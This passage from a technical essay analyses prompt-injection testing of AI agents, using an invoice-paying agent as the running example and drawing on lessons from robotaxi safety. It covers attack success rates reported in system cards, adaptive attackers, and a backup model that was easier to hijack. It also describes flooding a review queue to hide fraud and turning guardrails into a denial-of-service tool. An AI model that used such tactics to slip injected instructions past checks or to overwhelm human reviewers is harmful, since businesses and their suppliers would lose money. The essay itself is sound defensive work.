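Suppose 200 attempts all fail. The bound that the company used for clean invoices then puts the success rate at no more than about 1.5% per attempt, at 95% confidence. At a rate of 1.5%, another 200 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. So 200 failures do not rule out a success in the next 200, even on the generous assumption that the attempts are independent.

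The bound also covers only attackers like the one in the test. In June, Digital Applied (2026) cited Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, reporting a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on coding with 200 attempts per scenario. The September card lists 9.70% for the same model. Gray Swan, the security company that supplies the automated attacker, then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and the rate rose to 86.87%.

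Part of the first increase comes from a change in what Anthropic measured. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have a classifier that blocks risky cybersecurity requests, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. In the September coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests sent to Fable 5. Opus 4.8 had scored 2.09% in June, so the substitution probably does not explain the whole rise. But a test still has to include the backup model, because here a safeguard against using Claude for hacking sent most requests to a model that was easier to hijack.

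Anthropic also reports that the stronger attacker had no success in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but the classifier had already removed the other 64% of requests, which may have included the attacks most likely to work. The test doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled them.

An attack success rate of zero can also result from using old attacks. In Anthropic's browser test, testers developed attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then used them on later models. Against Fable 5.1, these attacks succeeded in ten of 110 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode stopped attacks that worked on the model alone, but the testers had not designed those attacks to get past it.

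Another team may find successful attacks where the first found none. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with attacks that succeed on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor works in AI security and has an interest in finding weaknesses, but one real success disproves an attack success rate of zero.

### Whether coding is safer than computer use

In February, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when it worked through a graphical interface. The same attacks never succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even after 200 attempts. A domain's author might reasonably have concluded that coding was safer and restricted agents to it.

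The later figures don't support that conclusion. All of these are without safeguards specific to prompt injection:

| Model and test | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | 0% | 17.8% |
| Sonnet 5, September | 0.3% | 2.25% |
| Sonnet 5, September, stronger coding attacker | 19.47% | 2.25% |
| Fable 5.1, September | 9.26% | 0.07% |
| Fable 5.1, September, collected attacks, 15 attempts | 0.3% | 4.1% |

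The last row uses a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan collected from public competitions. The system card therefore shows the same model as much weaker against attacks in coding on one test and in computer use on another.

Sonnet 5 gives the clearest evidence because no backup model answered its coding requests. Coding looked safer than computer use against the original attacker but far less safe against the stronger one, although the model and the 40 scenarios were the same. Most of the gap in these tables therefore probably reflects how hard attackers tried on each surface and, for Fable 5.1, also which model answered.

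Coding agents could still be harder to attack than agents that read a screen. A screen gives an attacker more to manipulate, such as images and layout, and altered pixels have misled even a quarantined model. To measure the difference, testers would have to run the same attacker against both kinds of agent, with the same goal, time and safeguards. Until somebody does, a domain should not treat limiting an agent to coding as a protection in itself. That limit may be useful for other reasons, for instance if the coding agent has no way to spend money.

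### Writing the result into the domain

The company now needs to state what the tests support, in a form that someone else can check. It needs one rate for ordinary content, another for a stated attack budget, and an expiry date. Suppose it repeats the six-week trial on the rewritten domain, again without an error, and then hires attackers for 60 separate campaigns, all of which fail. The claim could read:

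| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| System | Agent version 2, with the named model and its settings, any backup model, the filters and the payment software |
| Ordinary content | At most one wrong payment in 10,000 invoices, at 95% confidence, from 30,000 ordinary invoices |
| Under attack | An attacker with a copy of the agent, a week of rehearsal and 200 invoices from a registered supplier's mailbox obtained no forbidden payment in 60 campaigns; at 95% confidence, at most 5% of such campaigns would succeed |
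| Expiry | Three months after the test, or earlier if the company changes the model, a tool or a channel, or learns of an attack that works |

The settings belong in the first row because they are easy to get wrong. Gray Swan found that some runs in earlier Claude system cards had used the model's step-by-step thinking, even though they were labelled as having it switched off.

The two rates have to stay separate, because combining them would require the share of invoices that attackers write, which the attackers choose.

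The 5% bound is per campaign because the 200 invoices in a campaign come from one attacker with one set of ideas, so they aren't independent trials. Treating all 12,000 crafted invoices in the 60 campaigns as independent would give a bound of 0.025% per invoice, which would be falsely precise. The campaigns should also come from people or programs that work differently, or they will amount to fewer than 60 independent trials.

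Sixty week-long campaigns are expensive, and a small company may be able to afford only ten. If all ten failed, the bound would be 26%. Automated attackers reduce the cost, but the company should also use some human attackers, who often find attacks that programs miss. It could also ask the agent's maker to run the campaigns and share the results, provided the maker tests the same payment software.

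The budget in the claim should match a limit that the company enforces. If the mail server stops accepting a supplier's invoices after 200 in a week, a fraudster with one mailbox cannot exceed the tested number that week. Without such a limit, the claim covers only the first 200 invoices. Anthropic rightly points out that repeated attempts increase the risk of detection, but that helps the company only if somebody looks at the failures.

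Three months may be a reasonable expiry date, because measured attack success rates can more than double in less time. In July 2026, The Decoder reported that Gray Swan's collected attacks had success rates of 2.0% against Opus 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5 after 15 attempts. By 1 September, the rates were 4.8% and 6.5%. Gray Swan had added new attacks, and Anthropic's report included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Anthropic had also begun to count the backup model's answers, but those answers were no weaker on this benchmark.

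Fable 5.1 did better in September, at 1.0%, while the strongest model from another developer reached 9.2% and most were between 24% and 53%. Those rates will also become outdated. Anthropic leaves out models that competitors had attacked directly, because attacks work better on the model they were written for. The 1.0% is therefore the rate for attacks that people wrote for other models, and it may rise once they write attacks for Fable 5.1.

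Models change even faster than the claim expires. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, ten weeks after the September card. A company that switched to the new model would have had to test again, even if that model was better in every respect, because the old result describes a system the company no longer runs. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on prompt injection in the new model's card, and that section is the place to start when planning the new test.

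The company can rerun all the old attacks within a day of any update and save the 60 campaigns for the quarterly test. If the claim expires before the new test is finished, the agent should go back to preparing payments for a clerk to release.

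## Monitoring the domain when an attacker may want the fallback

The agent's fallback is to go back to preparing payments for a clerk. This protects the company's money but makes suppliers wait, and some attackers want only to cause that delay.

### How a car stops, and what an agent can do instead

A driverless car has to notice that conditions no longer match its domain, choose a response and carry it out. Philip Koopman and William Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that a safe stop can be complex, but that noticing the car has left its domain is harder still. If few people in the training data wore yellow, the software may not recognise a construction worker in yellow who is directing traffic, or may not detect a person at all, and so may not start the fallback.

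Carrying out the response can go wrong too. In one incident that Koopman and Widen describe, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but still hit the pedestrian. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging the person underneath. It should have stayed where it was, even though pulling over is usually safer than standing in a traffic lane.

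An agent has four main responses:

- *Pause*: it takes no further action.
- *Hand over*: it passes the case to a person.
- *Read-only*: it keeps reading and preparing payments but cannot release them.
- *Undo*: it reverses something it has already done.

A badly timed pause can leave a job half finished. If the invoice agent stops after sending a payment but before marking the purchase order as paid, it may pay the same order again when it restarts. The payment software should complete or cancel both steps before the pause takes effect. Timing also affects how easily a payment can be undone. If the software queues the day's payments until 17:00, a clerk can cancel any of them before then at no cost, but once the money has left, the company has to ask the bank to recover it.

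### The same cone, two errors

An opponent can try to cause an unnoticed exit from the domain or a false exit, in which the system starts the fallback although it could have continued safely. Traffic cones have been involved in both kinds of error.

In 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel protested against the testing of driverless cars in San Francisco by disabling robotaxis dozens of times, using a traffic cone placed on the hood. The car's lights flashed orange and it stayed still until somebody removed the cone, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*. Mission Local watched members stop a Waymo and a Cruise within 45 minutes one night. In the group's experience, company teams could arrive in as little as ten minutes.

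Stopping was a reasonable response, since a cone on the hood may block a sensor. But the street was as safe to drive on as before, and the activists chose the cone because they knew the car would stop.

Three years later, Waymo's cars drove past cones that should have kept them out. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a federal recall notice that lists at least eight entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the problem, but within days three more cars entered coned-off lanes. Whatever Waymo's written domain said about closed lanes, the cars drove as if the lanes were open. No attacker was involved, but the failures show that a fleet can be overcautious about one cone and still drive past a row of them.

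Engineers can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. If a filter scores each invoice for suspicion and holds those above a threshold, lowering the threshold stops more crafted invoices but delays more honest ones. With honest suppliers, the company could choose the threshold that costs least on average. Attackers change that calculation because they can choose which error to cause.

The false exit is usually easier to cause. A fraudster who wants to be paid has to find wording that the filter misses. A saboteur who wants an invoice held only has to include something the filter is known to catch, or invent a purchase order number. A more accurate filter makes the first attack harder but does nothing against the second. Such an invoice should be held, and a clerk then has to spend time on it.

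### When stopping causes harm

Koopman and Widen argue that a car which stops to avoid a crash may increase the risk to everyone else, for instance by blocking a fire engine. San Francisco's emergency services first reported 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents injured a person, but the cars delayed and distracted responders. A stop can also endanger the passenger. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that vandalism of a Waymo left a passenger helpless inside.

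Koopman and Widen want the definition of safety to include limits on what a vehicle may do to others, even when the vehicle estimates that the risk of a crash is low. For example, a car might have to leave the traffic lane whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, or avoid a street where another robotaxi has already got stuck.

Their argument holds without an attacker, but it is more useful when there is one. Nobody gains much by provoking a harmless stop, but if the stop blocks a fire station, a person with a cone can cause serious harm without touching the car's software. Their rules also need checking for misuse. If every robotaxi avoids a street where one has got stuck, somebody who stops a single car can close the street to the whole fleet.

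Someone may also have a commercial reason to stop the cars. In Denver in 2026, a man repeatedly boxed in Waymo's vehicles with cones and threw eggs at them. The attacks took little effort and did little damage. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) reports at least 30 attacks, after which Waymo had to take vehicles out of service and spend about $2,000 on cleaning. Tangermann's *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (2026) notes that the man's car belongs to a company that supplies vehicles to drivers for Lyft, a competitor. His motive is unknown, and prosecutors declined to bring charges.

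In July 2025, 50 people in San Francisco ordered Waymos to the same dead-end street at the same time. Each order was valid on its own. Waymo eventually disabled rides within two blocks until the morning, according to SFist (2025). This was a sensible fallback because it ended the pile-up and kept the service running in the rest of the city.

### Too many requests for help at once

A handover to a person works only if that person has time to respond. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to continue. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion,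 and Waymo temporarily paused its service in the area.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars, and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if remote staff handle each car separately.

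Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages but failed when one cause affected many cars at once. An attacker can create that situation on purpose.

Suppose the invoice company holds 2% of its 1,000 daily invoices for a clerk, and each takes five minutes. Review takes 100 minutes a day. Now an attacker raises the share to 20%:

| | 2% held | 20% held |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices to review each day | 20 | 200 |
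| Clerk time each day | 100 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
| Left over after one clerk's eight-hour day | 0 | 104 |
| Left over after five days | 0 | 520 |

Even two clerks working full time would fall slightly behind. A clerk working alone would have more than five days of work waiting after a week, and an honest supplier's new invoice would wait that long.

The queue also affects the $5,000 limit on fraud, which assumed detection within two days. If the clerk's phone calls to suppliers wait in the same queue and detection takes seven days, the limit rises to 5 × $500 × 7 = $17,500. An attacker could therefore flood the queue to hide a theft. A clerk who tried to clear all 200 invoices in one day would have less than two and a half minutes for each, which may not be enough time to phone a supplier.

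Two inexpensive rules help a great deal. First, the company can limit each supplier to about twice its normal number of invoices. A hijacked mailbox that normally sends five a week could send only ten, which take 50 minutes to review. Second, the clerk can take one invoice from each supplier in turn. If the 20 honest invoices come from 20 different suppliers and the rest come from one hijacked mailbox, the clerk reaches every honest one within 21 reviews, or 105 minutes, however many the attacker sends. An attacker with 180 hijacked mailboxes could still fill the queue, but that would take much more work.

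A sudden rise in held invoices is also a useful warning. If honest invoices were held independently at an average of 20 a day, a day with 40 or more would occur less than once in 50 years. In practice they are not independent. A bank merger, for example, could give dozens of suppliers new account numbers in the same week, so the clerk should investigate before assuming an attack.

The company may be tempted to relax the rule that caused a backlog. Waymo responded to the blackout by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. That is reasonable for power cuts, which do not react to the change. But an invoice fraudster could flood the queue, wait for the company to stop checking new accounts, and then send the invoice he wanted paid. When the queue is full, the remaining invoices should wait, even if the company is under pressure to pay them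 unchecked.

### Choosing a fallback for the invoice agent

The company can compare its options before it needs them:

| Fallback | Delay | Cost | Usefulness to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one invoice for a clerk | Hours, for that invoice | Five minutes of a clerk's time | Low, unless the attacker can send hundreds |
| Suspend one supplier | Perhaps a day, for that supplier | A phone call and some late payments | High for someone who wants to hurt that supplier |
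| Switch to read-only | Hours, for every invoice | Most of the work the agent saves | Moderate, because tired clerks may approve a fraud |
| Pause everything | Until somebody restarts the agent | Late payments to every supplier, then a backlog | High for someone who wants to hurt the company |
| Undo a payment | None for honest suppliers | The bank may not recover the money | Low for a saboteur; a thief gains if he can move the money first |

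Read-only mode takes more staff time than it appears to. A clerk who spent only 30 seconds on each of 1,000 prepared payments a day would need more than eight hours. Read-only mode suits a short emergency or a company with few invoices.

Holding one invoice is the best default because the delay affects only that invoice. The company should use a broader fallback only when it has evidence that a narrower one is not enough. A strange sentence in a PDF should never pause all payments, since anyone who can get a PDF to the agent could then stop the company from paying its bills. A payment that appears in the bank's records but not in the company's ledger would justify a full pause. This mismatch would be hard to cause with a supplier's email, and it suggests that the payment software has failed.

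Attackers can also target the software that checks the agent. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that they can use an agent's guardrails to deny service. The company therefore has to decide what happens when a check returns no result. Paying the invoice anyway would let a fraudster disable the check and then steal, so the software should hold the invoice and use the limits on each supplier to keep the queue manageable.

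These choices depend on what the agent does. Most suppliers can wait a day for $500, but an agent that forwards fault reports from a hospital's equipment could cause serious harm by pausing. Its fallback might have to be sending every report, unsorted, to a person.

### After an attack succeeds

The safety and security standards both cover what happens after release. During the operation phase, ISO 21448 calls for the manufacturer to monitor vehicles in the field and to evaluate and resolve newly discovered risks. Koopman and Widen note that UL 4600 goes further, because it allows for more uncertainty at release and requires indicators that track safety performance afterwards. For each security incident, ISO/SAE 21434 requires a response plan that sets out the remedies, who is responsible for them, who must be told and when the incident counts as closed.

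The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same event. Suppose the agent makes one wrong payment in a month of 20,000 invoices. The company's tested claim is that at most one payment in 10,000 will be wrong, so a team that looked only at the rate could record the error and change nothing. That would be right if an honest supplier's template caused the error, but if a fraudster caused it, he has an attack that works and can repeat it the next morning. The company should find out the cause before adding the payment to its statistics.

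If it was an attack, a workable order is:

1. Stop payments through the route that the attack used, and revoke the agent's credentials.
2. Save the email, the PDF, everything else the agent read and the payment log before restarting anything.
3. Ask the bank to recall the money, and search the archive for similar invoices that the agent has already paid.
4. Remove any notes the agent has saved since it first read the attacker's text, because an instruction may survive in them.
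5. Tell the agent's maker and the supplier whose mailbox the attacker used.
6. Repair the weakness and have testers attack the repair, knowing how it works.
7. Restore the permission only if the repair withstands them.

The first step comes before the diagnosis because stopping one payment route for a few hours causes little disruption. The fourth step is easy to forget. A car that has driven past a false road sign is usually no longer affected by it, but an agent with saved notes may carry the attacker's text into later jobs.

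### One attack and every copy of the agent

A software weakness is usually present in every copy, whereas brake wear varies from car to car. Waymo's November recall covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The problem is worse for agents because an attacker can send the same text to every customer within minutes. The maker should therefore treat one confirmed attack as a failure of all copies and narrow their domain until it has repaired them.

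*Adaptive Operational Design Domain* (Mut, Sauter et al., 2024) proposes something similar for damaged vehicles. If a car's maximum braking force falls from 3 kN to 1.5 kN, its domain shrinks to situations that need less than 1 kN, and it keeps driving at a lower top speed. An agent's maker can also narrow the agent's domain and keep it running. But a car can measure its weakened brakes, whereas nothing inside the agent changes when a fraudster discovers a phrase that works on it, so somebody has to report the attack.

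California's response to the freeway incidents shows how a regulator can narrow a domain and why a repair needs evidence. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars entered construction zones. It recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software fix and resumed the rides in late July. After further incidents, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways starting 11 November, until the company shows that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets but continued to provide more than half a million trips a week on surface streets.

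The invoice agent's maker could stop allowing the five daily payments to unconfirmed accounts. Across 10,000 customers, who could each lose up to $2,500 a day through these payments, the possible loss is $25 million a day. Without these payments, up to five suppliers per customer would have to wait for a phone call, but the agent could still pay confirmed accounts.

This fallback is the most tempting for a saboteur because a false report from one customer could slow payments at 10,000 companies. The maker can narrow the domain as soon as it receives a credible report, but should try to reproduce the attack on its own copy within a day, using the saved invoice. If the attack succeeds, the restriction stays until testers have tried and failed to break the repair. If the attack fails, the maker should check whether the customer had a different version or different settings before lifting the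 restriction for everyone else.
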